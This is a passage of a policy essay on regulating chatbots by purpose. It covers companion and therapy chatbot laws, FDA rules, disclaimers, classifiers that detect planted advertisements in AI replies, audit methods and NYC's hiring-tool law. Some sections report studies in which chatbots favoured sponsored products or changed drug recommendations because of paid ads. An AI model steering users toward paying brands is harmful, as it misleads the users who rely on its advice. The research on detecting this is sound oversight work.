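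The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support in the same month. The guidance explains when software that makes recommendations to doctors and other professionals is not regulated as a device, which depends partly on whether the professionals can check the basis for a recommendation themselves. This exclusion doesn't cover chatbots that advise patients directly, so their makers have a strong reason to avoid medical claims. For example, when OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, in wording close to the statute's.

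New York applies similar reasoning to supplements. It bans the sale to minors of diet pills and supplements that companies label, market or otherwise represent as helping with weight loss or muscle building. The Second Circuit has let the law stand against a First Amendment challenge from the supplement industry. Rules like this are relatively easy to enforce because the evidence is on the packet or the website. Their weakness is that two products with the same effects can be subject to different rules because one company advertised more carefully.

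### The sleep answer from three different products

Suppose the sleepless user gets the same comfort, breathing exercise and supplement suggestion as before, but nobody has paid for the supplement to be mentioned. All these rules classify the product or service, so the same reply can have different legal consequences depending on where the user typed the message. The table compares a general assistant sold for writing and research, a companion app sold as a friend, and an app sold as therapy.

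| Rule | General assistant | Companion app | Therapy app |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Probably covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| New York companion law | Probably exempt | Covered if it shows all three behaviours | Probably covered if it shows all three |
| GUARD Act, as amended | Unclear | Covered | Probably covered |
| Idaho's 2026 act | Probably covered | Covered | Unclear |
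| Illinois therapy law | Probably outside | Unclear | Covered |
| FDA device rules | Probably outside | Probably outside | Covered if it claims to treat a disorder |

California and New York probably treat the general assistant differently. The reply is some evidence that the assistant can meet social needs and shows that people don't use it only for productivity, so California's exemption doesn't apply. New York's exemption does, because the company primarily designed and marketed the assistant for research and efficiency, and one late-night conversation doesn't change that. The company would have a weaker case if it advertised the assistant as something to talk to about anything. Even without the exemption, an assistant with no memory of earlier conversations would fall outside New York's law because it wouldn't meet the first of the three conditions.

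Whether the GUARD Act covers the chatbot depends partly on which words "sustained" modifies. If it modifies only "interpersonal relationship", a single emotional exchange could be enough, such as this one, in which the user disclosed anxiety and the chatbot offered comfort. If it also modifies "emotional interaction", one exchange is probably too little. EFF accepts that the amended bill is narrower but says that questions about its reach remain. Coverage matters a great deal to a sleepless 16-year-old because the bill would bar minors from using a covered chatbot at all, not only for conversations about feelings.

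Idaho's act exempts services designed to provide outputs on "a narrow and discrete topic", and the maker of a therapy app could argue that mental health is one. The argument is weak if the app will discuss users' jobs, marriages and childhoods, as therapy tends to do. If the argument succeeded, the app would have no duty under the act to respond to suicidal users, even though it is the product that people in distress are most likely to choose.

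Illinois is the only state in the table where the reply could make a product illegal. When the therapy app suggests the breathing exercise, the suggestion is part of a service that the seller provides to improve mental health, and no licensed professional is involved. The same suggestion from the general assistant is more like advice in a magazine. The companion app is harder to classify, because a company that promises its users will feel less lonely has arguably promised to improve their mental health without using the word "therapy".

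The FDA would consider the reply mainly as evidence of what the product does. A breathing exercise for a bad night is an ordinary wellness suggestion. Telling the user that they had an anxiety disorder and should take the supplement for it would look like diagnosis and treatment, but the FDA would still have to connect that output to something the company claimed, designed or knowingly distributed for that use. One unexpected reply from a general assistant would be weak evidence of such a connection.

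### What a "not therapy" disclaimer proves

A disclaimer shows what a company has told its users, which makes it harder for a regulator to argue that the company promised treatment. It may also lead some users to rely on the chatbot less, but it doesn't prove anything about how the chatbot behaves or what the company built it to do.

How much a disclaimer helps a company depends on the rule. Under California's capability test, it is almost irrelevant, because a chatbot can meet someone's social needs while telling them it isn't a friend. In New York, a disclaimer can support a company's claim about how it markets a product, but the exemption for efficiency tools also requires the product's design to match that claim. In Illinois, it could help a company answer a charge of advertising therapy, but would help less against a charge of providing it. Disclaimers would probably matter most under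 the Pennsylvania and Louisiana bills that Gluck and Fryc describe, which cover chatbots that talk like therapists and also lead users to reasonably believe they are getting mental health treatment.

A disclaimer has little effect when the rest of the product contradicts it. Ibarra (2026), in *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, described a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening. It reassures anxious users and narrates its own compassionate expression, but comes with a notice in smaller type to treat everything it says as fiction. A user may well understand from the notice that no human is typing and still take the advice seriously, because the notice barely affects the impression of expertise. The California bill in Ibarra's article would let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy, so the character's conduct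 would matter more than the notice.

The FDA took a similar view of design in July 2025, when it sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands. Whoop described its blood pressure feature as a wellness tool and told users it was not for medical use. The FDA responded that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high and low blood pressure. The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 allows some wearables to estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes, so companies can't assume that its view of what a design implies will stay the same.

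Conversation has no such fixed link to a diagnosis, so a regulator would need to look at more of the product. An app contradicts its claim to be "not therapy" if it gives users a depression questionnaire every week, sets treatment goals and reminds them of their next session. A general assistant that answers one worried message with a breathing exercise does not, even if the user thinks of it as a therapist. Products between these two are harder to classify. For example, a companion app might remember a user's panic attacks and ask about them each evening. Its maker may only have wanted to keep the user coming back, but the feature works much like a therapist's follow-up.

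Laws that dictate what companies say about therapy can also make those statements much less useful as evidence of which companies offer it. The GUARD Act would make every public chatbot tell users, at the start of each conversation and regularly afterwards, that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. A therapy app and a recipe assistant would display the same disclaimer. Idaho's act forbids operators to program a chatbot to state explicitly that it is designed to provide professional mental health care. Both rules may still stop some users from being misled.

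## Enforcing purpose categories with classifiers

A regulator that doesn't trust a company's account of its chatbot can examine the chatbot's replies. People can read only a tiny fraction of them, so checking every reply requires a classifier. Companies also need classifiers to apply their own rules, such as OpenAI's policy of keeping ads out of conversations about a sensitive health condition. The closest published tests cover advertising in chatbot replies and what people use chatbots for. Some classifiers did very well in these tests, but a high score can mean much less than it seems to.

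### From a definition to a flag

Somebody who wants a classifier for paid mentions in chatbot replies has to do five things:

1. Define what counts as a paid mention.
2. Have people label example replies.
3. Train a model on the labelled examples, or write a prompt that describes the category to a general language model.
4. Choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a reply.
5. Decide what happens to flagged replies.

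A definition can fail if it depends on facts that a reader can't see. *CHASM* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies covert advertising on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. It defines a covert advertisement as a post whose author promotes a product for money from the brand and disguises the promotion as ordinary content. But the people who labelled the posts saw only the text, images and comments, so their guidelines told them to look for purchase links, sales language and a focus on a single brand. An enthusiastic customer could meet all these criteria without being paid. The labels therefore record whether a post looks like paid promotion, even though the definition requires actual payment.

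Labelling also depends on the labellers' judgement. Five students worked through 4,992 RedNote posts and classified 612 of them as covert advertisements. One student first decided whether a post concerned a product or service, and if it did, three students voted. To check the work, the researchers hid 50 test questions among the posts, whose answers they had agreed on in discussion. A single student matched 78% of these answers, and the voting procedure raised this to 94%. The 94% therefore measures agreement with the researchers, not with any brand's accounts.

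In the third step, the model may apply the category differently from the people who defined it. When Zheng and colleagues gave 15 models only a description of covert advertising, GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.60. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the labelled posts, and its F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.76. A few thousand posts can't have made a small model much more capable, so it had mostly learned what these researchers meant by a covert advertisement. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better without training.

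A lower threshold catches more of the regulated items but also flags more unregulated ones. Models that only answer yes or no also have a threshold, but nobody chose it. On the RedNote posts, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 92% of the covert advertisements, but only 27% of the posts it flagged were covert advertisements. Qwen2.5-7B, before its training, found only 38% of them, but 47% of its flags were correct. The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

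That in turn depends on what happens to a flagged reply. A wrong flag does little damage if it sends the reply to a human reviewer. If it deletes the reply automatically, the user who can't sleep loses a breathing exercise because the chatbot also mentioned magnesium.

### How far labellers agree

Researchers often report agreement between two labellers as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by chance:

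kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people label 100 replies, each marks 10 as regulated, and they agree on 90. If both had chosen their 10 at random, they would both mark a reply as regulated 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and as unregulated 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

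The 90% agreement is misleadingly high because most of the replies were easy. The two people must have flagged five of the same replies as regulated, and each must have flagged five that the other did not. So they agreed on only five of the 15 replies that either of them flagged. If each had flagged half of the replies, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. This matters for rules that depend on purpose because the categories they regulate are often rare.

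For the RedNote posts, Zheng and colleagues report an initial kappa of 0.65, using a version for more than two labellers. They call this agreement moderate and attribute it to the ambiguity of the task. The labellers were students who used the platform for at least an hour a day and had to pass a test on the guidelines before starting, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

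A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right. If a paid mention reads exactly like honest advice, all the labellers may miss it and agree perfectly. A low kappa makes any classifier's score harder to interpret, because a model that matches one careful labeller will often fail to match another.

Labelling is expensive, so researchers increasingly leave most of it to a language model. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *NaiAD*, did this when scoring the relevance, persuasiveness and other qualities of 58,999 replies that contained advertisements. They warn that models used as judges have systematic biases, including being too strict about commercial intent. To correct for this, they had people score 684 of the replies and adjusted the model's scores to fit. This is a sensible way to correct a consistent bias, but people scored only about 1% of the dataset, so it relies on the model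 making the same kinds of mistakes in the rest. A regulator that used a model to label replies as "commercial" would need a similar check, or it might enforce the model's bias against advertising instead of the law.

### Advertisements that researchers planted

In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) say they know of no public dataset of real advertisements written by language models. Researchers have therefore planted their own advertisements. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and writes an answer from what it finds.

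The first of these datasets, Webis Generated Native Ads 2024, comes from *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* by Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024). They sent 4,868 search queries on ten commercial topics, such as banking, healthcare and holidays, to two conversational search engines, YouChat and Microsoft Copilot, and got 11,303 usable replies. GPT-4 then inserted advertisements into copies of these replies, changing one sentence in each, and the researchers kept 6,041 of the results. Planting advertisements has a large advantage over labelling posts from RedNote, because the researchers know exactly which sentences they asked for.

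Small models trained on this data did very well. One of them, MPNet, reached 98% precision and 97% recall, compared with 48% and 77% for GPT-4 itself, which received only a prompt. When the researchers left the tested topic out of the training data, MPNet's precision fell to 88% for healthcare and 84% for holidays, but it still found nearly every advertisement.

GPT-4 had written all the advertisements, however, and often introduced them with the same few phrases. Schmidt and colleagues found that the small models had learned to recognise these phrases, so the test partly measured how well the models recognised GPT-4's writing habits.

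In *TeamCMU at Touché*, Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the 2024 dataset, and it got about 98% of the held-out examples right. But it found only 33% to 35% of advertisements that a different model had written in more varied styles. The team then added a wider range of advertisements to the training data, along with neutral product descriptions so that the classifier would not treat every product name as a sales pitch. The best version found 89% to 92% of the same varied advertisements.

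That version then entered a competition at Touché, a series of shared research tasks on argumentation. The organisers had built a new dataset with replies from four search engines and advertisements written by several models. On this dataset, the improved classifier had a precision of 94.5% but a recall of only 47.9%, so it missed more than half of the advertisements. It still came third among 16 entries, including the organisers' baselines. The winner had a precision of 78.8% and a recall of 75.8%. Training on varied styles had clearly helped the classifier detect advertisements in those styles, but the organisers' advertisements differed from them.

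### Scores on unfamiliar styles

Heineking and colleagues tested this problem more systematically in 2026. They trained seven classifiers on Webis Generated Native Ads 2025, a dataset that grew out of the competition. Its advertisements promote products and services that the researchers collected from real sponsored search results. The test set has 1,904 replies with an advertisement and 4,316 without.

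The researchers then made nine new versions of the test. They kept the 4,316 ordinary replies and had models rewrite the advertisements in the other 1,904. Some versions changed the style, some used newer models to write the advertisements, and some did both. An advertisement could be open or understated, and it could appeal to emotions or give practical reasons. Because the products, the queries and the rest of each reply stayed the same, any change in the number of advertisements a classifier found must have come from the new wording.

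| Classifier | Recall on familiar advertisements | Lowest recall on the nine new tests |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each word | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| BERT, labelling each word | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, comparing sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, comparing sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, comparing sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| Support vector machine | 81.2% | 50.8% |

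Most of the classifiers found significantly fewer advertisements in most of the new tests. Understated advertisements were harder to find than open ones, and practical ones were usually harder than emotional ones. In the hardest test, recall fell by more than half for the random forest, a simple method based on which words occur in a sentence. Such methods are attractive because they can run on a phone, but their scores on familiar data are weak evidence of how well they will work next year.

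The best classifier, in the top row of the table, missed 3 of the 1,904 familiar advertisements and only 22 in its worst test. It processes each word in the context of the whole reply, and Heineking and colleagues suggest that this lets it detect patterns such as praise attached to a product name. Classifiers' poor performance on unfamiliar styles is therefore at least partly an engineering problem, which newer methods have greatly reduced.

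Even this classifier was much less accurate at marking where an advertisement begins and ends. The researchers asked it to label the product, the advertiser and the remaining promotional text, and counted a passage as found only if every word had the correct label. Its F1 score was 0.80 on familiar advertisements and 0.69 in the hardest test. A court or regulator would need these boundaries to treat the advertisement separately from the rest of a reply. Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* made marking them part of the next competition, which also asked teams to remove the advertisement and leave a fluent, relevant answer. In the example on its page, a user asks for a cheap cold-brew coffee maker, and the reply describes three and ends with a promotion for a tea company's bottle. That promotion can be deleted without losing any of the answer, but deleting a sentence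 that both comforts the sleepless user and recommends the supplement would also remove the comfort.

All these experiments added the advertisement after a model had written the reply. Heineking and colleagues note this limit and want to test replies that an advertiser has influenced from the start. Such replies may contain no separate advertising passage for a classifier to detect. In the drug advertisement experiment described earlier, a labelled ad changed which drug the models recommended, and a recommendation for one drug looks much like a recommendation for another.

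The bigger difference from enforcement is that nobody paid for these advertisements. A reply counts as an advertisement in the Webis data because a researcher told a model to promote something, and the classifiers learned to detect the wording such instructions produce. Since paid and unpaid mentions can be identical, a classifier that reads only the text can at best estimate how often similar mentions are paid for.

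The chatbot company knows which brands have paid, so it could find every reply that names one of them with an ordinary text search, without estimating anything. A law requiring companies to keep records of these payments and replies would make the outside classifier much less important. Without access to the records, a regulator could still use a classifier to decide which companies to investigate, but its flags would be weak evidence against any particular reply.

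### What people use chatbots for

Rules about hiring or therapy depend less on promotional wording and more on what a conversation is about. The best-known attempt to classify conversations this way is a 2025 study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and outside economists. Co-author David Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that they had asked a language model whether each message was, for example, work-related or a request for teaching, product recommendations or personal advice. Messages on consumer plans were evenly divided between work and personal use in June 2024, but nearly three-quarters were personal a year later.

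The researchers compared the model's answers with human classifications, partly on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had volunteered. A critical commentary, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, objects that this check covered only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed with each other. A sample of 149 contains plenty of examples of a common category such as work, but far too few of rare categories. If emotional conversations made up 2.9% of the sample, Anthropic's figure for Claude, there would be about four of them, and missing one would reduce the measured recall from 100% to 75%.

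The commentary also points out that someone who asks for help learning Python may want a new career or a hobby, but the study's classifier had to label the message as either work or non-work. Giving a conversation several labels, as Anthropic's researchers did, doesn't help here, because the purpose depends on the user's plans, which the request may not reveal.

Knowing what a user wants would not always settle the legal category. A classifier could probably recognise a request to rank 200 CVs quite reliably, but not tell whether it came from a recruiter or a careers teacher. The chatbot could ask, but it could not check the answer. The assistant's tier under the European Commission's draft guidelines also depends mostly on the provider's marketing and terms, which don't appear in the conversation.

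A few lawyers could read all of those documents, because there are a limited number of general assistants on the market and each has one set of terms. A language model could read them instead, and might save a regulator some time. The case for classifiers is much stronger when a rule applies to individual replies, because there are too many replies for people to read.

### One reply in a hundred

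Those large numbers also cause the most trouble for classifiers. Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 replies, and 10,000 of them (1%) belong in a regulated category. A classifier with a recall of 95% that wrongly flags 2% of the other replies would catch 9,500 regulated replies, miss 500, and flag 19,800 unregulated ones. Only 9,500 of its 29,300 flags would be correct, a precision of 32%.

This classifier has lower error rates than the one in the first section's example, but its precision is slightly lower because the category is rarer. Even if its recall improved so that it found all 10,000 regulated replies, precision would rise only to 34%. Reducing the false-positive rate would help far more. If the classifier wrongly flagged one unregulated reply in a thousand instead of one in fifty, there would be 990 false positives and a precision of 91%.

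Human reviewers could remove the wrong flags. At two minutes each, 29,300 flags would take one person about 24 weeks full-time. For a chatbot that sends 800 million replies a week, the same error rates would require nearly 20,000 full-time reviewers. Checking the flags with a second classifier costs much less, but it only works well if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Heineking and colleagues compared the advertisements that their classifiers missed. Of the advertisements missed by at least one of the two most similar classifiers, MiniLM and MPNet, about 45% were missed by both.

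The same arithmetic applies to the published test scores. In the 2026 test, 31% of the replies contained advertisements, which is convenient for comparing classifiers but probably far more than in most real conversations. On the familiar test set, the random forest had a precision of 88%. If its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same and only 1% of replies contained an advertisement, its precision would fall to about 15%. The best classifier's precision would fall from 99.5% to roughly 80%, which might be good enough to send cases to a reviewer but not to punish anyone automatically. The random forest's threshold would also need to change, because the researchers chose it for data in which nearly a third of the replies contained advertisements.

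The false-positive rate could also be lower in practice. The Webis queries are mostly about things people buy, so even the ordinary replies mention many products. A classifier might make fewer mistakes on conversations about homework or grief, but this would need to be tested.

A classifier that is too inaccurate to judge single replies can still measure how common a category is. In the million-reply example, the classifier flags 2.93% of replies, nearly three times the true share. Anyone who knows its error rates can correct this figure by subtracting the false-positive rate, then dividing by the difference between the recall and the false-positive rate. That gives (2.93 − 2) / (95 − 2), or 1%. The ChatGPT study could therefore give a useful picture of overall usage even if it misclassified many individual messages. The correction only works while the error rates are up to date. If a new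 style of advertising cut recall from 95% to 59% and nobody noticed, the same formula would give 0.6%, and the regulator would wrongly think that advertising had become rarer.

### Model errors and disagreement about the category

Schmidt and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 was actually wrong when its answers differed from those of human labellers. They took 50 replies in which it had missed a planted advertisement and 50 replies without advertisements that it had flagged. Three people then labelled all 100 without knowing which were which, and the researchers resolved disagreements by majority vote.

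The people found an advertisement in 47 of the 50 replies where GPT-4 had missed one. These were ordinary model errors, which better models can avoid. The small trained models in the same study already avoided most of them, and the best classifier of 2026 makes very few such errors.

In 26 of the 50 sampled false positives, however, most of the labellers agreed with GPT-4 that the reply was advertising, and in seven of these all three did. The search engines had drawn on companies' own websites and reproduced some of their promotional tone before anyone inserted advertisements. If the sample is typical and these flags count as correct, GPT-4's precision rises from 48% to about 75%.

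Schmidt and colleagues consider such flags correct for an ad blocker, whose users want to avoid sales talk whatever its origin. The flags would be wrong under a rule about paid mentions, since the search engine copied a company's promotional language without being paid. Under a rule about misleading product claims, payment might not matter. The people who write the rule have to choose among these categories, because a better classifier cannot show which one the law should use. Until they choose, engineers could spend a long time correcting classifications that half of the labellers think are right.

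Clearer instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement. Touché's *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* addresses a similar problem in another field, where researchers have labelled sentences as arguments or non-arguments under different guidelines. The task gives each system the guidelines along with the sentence, so the system can apply the labellers' definition. A classifier for a rule that depends on purpose could likewise take the regulator's guidance as input with every reply. If the guidance changed, the regulator could rerun the classifier without collecting thousands of new labels. But the classifier will still give an answer when the guidance doesn't settle a case.

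The wording of the category also matters, because "Does this reply contain a product recommendation?" is much easier to answer than "Is this reply primarily commercial?" A labeller can answer the first by pointing at a sentence. The Webis classifiers all handle questions of the first kind, so their scores don't show how well a model would apply a primary-purpose test. Two people judging the reply to the sleepless user could know about the payment, agree that one sentence was an advertisement and the rest was comfort, and still disagree about which purpose was the main one. A rule that counted any reply with a paid mention as commercial, similar to the FCC's treatment of dual-purpose calls, would remove that disagreement.

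Some doubtful cases can be resolved only with evidence of payment from outside the text, not with a better model or a clearer rule. Among the labeled RedNote posts, some may have contained clues that a student overlooked, others were borderline under the guidelines, and in others the payment would have left no trace.

Majority voting hides the students' disagreements, because a post that split them two to one gets the same label as a post they all agreed on. A regulator that builds its own dataset should keep the individual votes. If trained labellers applying the rule disagree about a reply, the company that sent it could reasonably have judged it differently from the regulator, and a penalty would be hard to justify however confident the classifier was.

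## Enforcing purpose categories with audits

A regulator can examine how a company behaves over thousands of replies, and why, even when it can't fairly punish the company for one doubtful reply. An auditor can work from a sample, read both contracts and conversations, and spend weeks on a question that a classifier has to answer in a fraction of a second. How much the auditor learns about purpose depends mostly on which records they can get.

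### Documents, test prompts, logs and money

Documents are the easiest evidence to obtain. An auditor can learn a provider's stated purpose by reading its instructions, marketing, contracts and terms of service. Stated purpose largely determines intended purpose under the EU AI Act, and these documents are enough to catch a provider whose marketing promotes a use that its terms forbid. But an auditor can't tell from them whether recruiters use an assistant whose provider has consistently excluded hiring.

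Test prompts show what a system tends to do and who benefits from it. Wu and colleagues used them to find models that favoured sponsored products. An auditor could pose as a user who can't sleep, send a chatbot a thousand differently worded messages, and count how often each supplement brand appears in the replies. This needs no cooperation from the company. However, the test can't show whether a preference for one brand comes from a contract or from the web pages the model learned from. It also doesn't show how often real users get such replies, and a company that recognised the auditor's accounts could switch off sponsored mentions for them.

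Usage logs show what people do with a system and how often. For example, they might show that a firm's staff rank job applicants every week with the same standing instructions, which is good evidence that the firm has turned a general assistant into a hiring tool. But if a log shows only one pasted stack of CVs, an auditor couldn't tell whether the user was a recruiter or a careers teacher. Logs also contain many private conversations, so an auditor usually needs the company's consent or a legal power to read them.

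To learn why a company made its system behave a certain way, an auditor needs payment records, the company's instructions to the model and internal messages. Judges relied on similar evidence in the cases about the supplement guide and the supermarket's tribute to Michael Jordan. Only such evidence can distinguish a paid mention from an unpaid one with the same wording. It helps less with the CVs, because nobody pays for a particular ranking.

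An auditor who reads the payment records before the logs knows which brand names to look for in the logs and doesn't have to guess.

### Purpose as part of a plan

In most of these audits, the auditor has to infer a purpose from what somebody did. For example, US law lets hospital staff use medical records only for certain purposes, such as treatment and billing, so an auditor who sees that a physician sent a record somewhere has to work out why. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) uses hospital privacy rules to study when such inferences are sound. It proposes that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

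On this definition, the plan doesn't have to succeed. A physician who sends an X-ray to a specialist has sent it for treatment even if the specialist can't identify the problem. The action also doesn't have to be the only way of achieving the purpose, since the physician might have chosen between two equally good specialists. But it can't be redundant. If the physician already had the diagnosis, the patient could have been treated just as well without the specialist, so sending the X-ray wasn't for treatment.

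To make this precise, Tschantz and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. It has five parts:

- a set of states, such as "the X-ray is unclear"
- a set of actions
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another
- a reward for each action in each state, which measures how well it serves one chosen purpose
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less.

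A plan assigns an action to every state. The best plan has the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward from the first action, r₁ the reward from the second, and so on. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude any plan with pointless extra steps at the end, because ordinary planning models don't penalise those steps.

An audit of a rule such as "use records only for treatment" then goes like this:

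1. Model what the person could have done and what would probably have followed.
2. Set the rewards to measure treatment and nothing else.
3. Work out every sequence of actions that a best plan for treatment could produce.
4. Compare these with the log. If the logged actions match none of them, the person broke the rule. If they match at least one, the audit is inconclusive.

In the paper's example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. After taking an X-ray, the physician can make a diagnosis immediately 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the X-ray has to go to the private practice, whose analysis leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 points for treatment, and second opinions add nothing.

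Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. With a clear X-ray, diagnosing immediately is worth 0.9 × 12, or 10.8. Sending the X-ray to the practice first delays the diagnosis by a step and reduces its value to 0.81 × 12, or 9.72. No best plan for treatment sends a clear X-ray to the practice, so an auditor who finds this in the log has proof of a violation. With an unclear X-ray, sending it is the only way to get a diagnosis, so the log is consistent with treatment. But the practice earns money from each referral, and a physician who cared only about money would have sent that X-ray too. If profit was the real motive, the auditor can't show it, which Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability".

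The auditor can use the same comparison to check a rule that forbids a purpose, such as "do not use records for profit". The auditor sets the rewards to measure profit, and if the logged actions match no best plan for profit, the physician has obeyed the rule. If they match one, the audit is again inconclusive. When a log is consistent with both profit and treatment, Tschantz and colleagues advise the auditor to work on other cases instead, because the physician can always explain the actions as treatment.

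They also claim that the physician's whole strategy, not only the one referral, could be for profit. The numbers in their model don't support this. Sending a clear X-ray earns the practice as much as sending an unclear one, so a physician who wanted only money would send both. An auditor with the records of a few hundred patients could therefore rule out profit as the only purpose, but not a mixed purpose. A physician might send only the unclear X-rays, as good treatment requires, but choose the private practice over an equally good competitor because of the fee. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), an earlier version of the paper, says that people usually pursue several purposes at once, which can make it difficult to determine which purpose an action is for.

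### Whether people mean this by "purpose"

Tschantz and colleagues tested their definition in an online survey. Participants read a hospital policy that allowed staff to share a patient's record with an outside specialist only to treat the patient. They then read four short stories about a case worker who shared a record. The stories differed in whether the case worker had planned to treat the patient or to cut costs, and in whether the specialist's treatment worked. The researchers excluded 20 people who had misread the stories, which left 187 sets of answers.

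When the case worker had planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said that the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the case worker had planned to cut costs but the treatment happened to work, 71% said that the case worker had broken the policy, and 24% disagreed. Most people judged by the plan, although a sizeable minority gave some weight to the result. However, the stories stated the case worker's plan, which auditors seldom know, and stating it may have prompted people to think about plans.

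### Applying the planning model to chatbots

Suppose a rule lets a chatbot recommend products to distressed users only in order to help them. If the supplement in the reply to the sleepless user does nothing for sleep, the user would be just as well off without the recommendation, and an auditor could rule out helping as its purpose. If the supplement helps slightly, a chatbot that wanted only to help might also have mentioned it, so the audit is inconclusive. Naming the brand is harder to justify than naming the mineral, because the paying brand's magnesium presumably works no better than any other shop's, though the company could answer that a specific product is easier to buy.

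The ranked CVs are harder still, because a recruiter and a careers teacher both want an accurate ranking and would take the same steps to get one. The logs differ only when the system does something beyond ranking, such as inviting the top three candidates to an interview, which fits the recruiter's plan but not the teacher's. An agent that does the whole job therefore leaves better evidence of its user's purpose than a chatbot that stops at the list.

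The model is risky as a basis for penalties because it assumes that the person under audit plans perfectly. An honest physician who misreads a clear X-ray and sends it to a specialist would fail the audit, and Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that this holds people to an unrealistic standard. Language models also make mistakes, so a useless recommendation may just be an error. An auditor can reduce this problem by sending a chatbot the same request many times, which nobody can do with a physician. A useless recommendation that appears once is probably a mistake, but if it appears in a third of replies and always names the same brand, someone should check whether the chatbot's operator has a contract with that brand.

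The auditor also has to build the model, and so has to know what the person or system could have done instead. Even a small example, in which a physician chooses between reading patients' records and studying medical literature, had more than 16,000 states, and a single audit took up to 70 minutes on a laptop of the time. Computers are much faster now, but describing the alternatives is still the difficult part. An open-ended conversation has too many possible replies to list.

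### New York City's hiring tools

New York City has tried an audit law that depends on a tool's purpose. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit itself requires little judgement about purpose. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any category. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules do,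 however, call for historical data from the employer's own use of the tool or, in some circumstances, from other employers' use. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a general assistant may not have kept that data.

The difficult judgement comes earlier, when an employer decides whether its software counts as a hiring tool. Under the city's rules, it counts only if the employer relies on the software's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A recruiter who asks for the best ten of 200 CVs and reads only those ten is probably covered, while one who reads all 200 and treats the ranking as a second opinion probably isn't. Both could enter the same prompt and get the same output, and nobody outside the office would know how the recruiter had used the ranking.

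Employers make this decision themselves. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says they have "unfettered discretion" over it, and cites a 2024 study by Groves and colleagues that found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. That is very few for a city of New York's size, but it doesn't prove that employers were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, have one that it considers too minor to count, or be in violation, so the study couldn't determine how many required audits were missing.

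The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, later audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because of poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one.

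These potential violations were not yet proven, but the gap is too large to blame on a few borderline cases. A more careful department could presumably have found many of them, but better reviews would help less with employers that don't disclose their tools. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, and applicants are often unaware that a tool has screened them. Those applicants can't complain about the tool, which weakens enforcement because Local Law 144, like Illinois's therapy law, relies partly on complaints.

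### How EU authorities can challenge a classification

The EU AI Act also lets providers classify their own systems, but it requires some of them to leave a record. A provider may claim that a system on the Annex III list is exempt because it performs only a minor task. Article 6(4) then requires the provider to document its reasons before putting the system on the market and to give them to a national authority on request. Article 49 requires it to register the system in an EU database. In 2025, the European Commission proposed abolishing this registration. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* indicates that the amending law of 2026 changed the duty but kept it for providers that consider their systems exempt.

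An authority can use the database to choose which claims to check. If it has sufficient reason to think that an exempt system is really high-risk, Article 80 requires it to evaluate the system against the conditions for exemption and the Commission's guidelines. If the system doesn't qualify for the exemption, the provider has to make it comply by a deadline the authority sets. A provider that fails to do so can face a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

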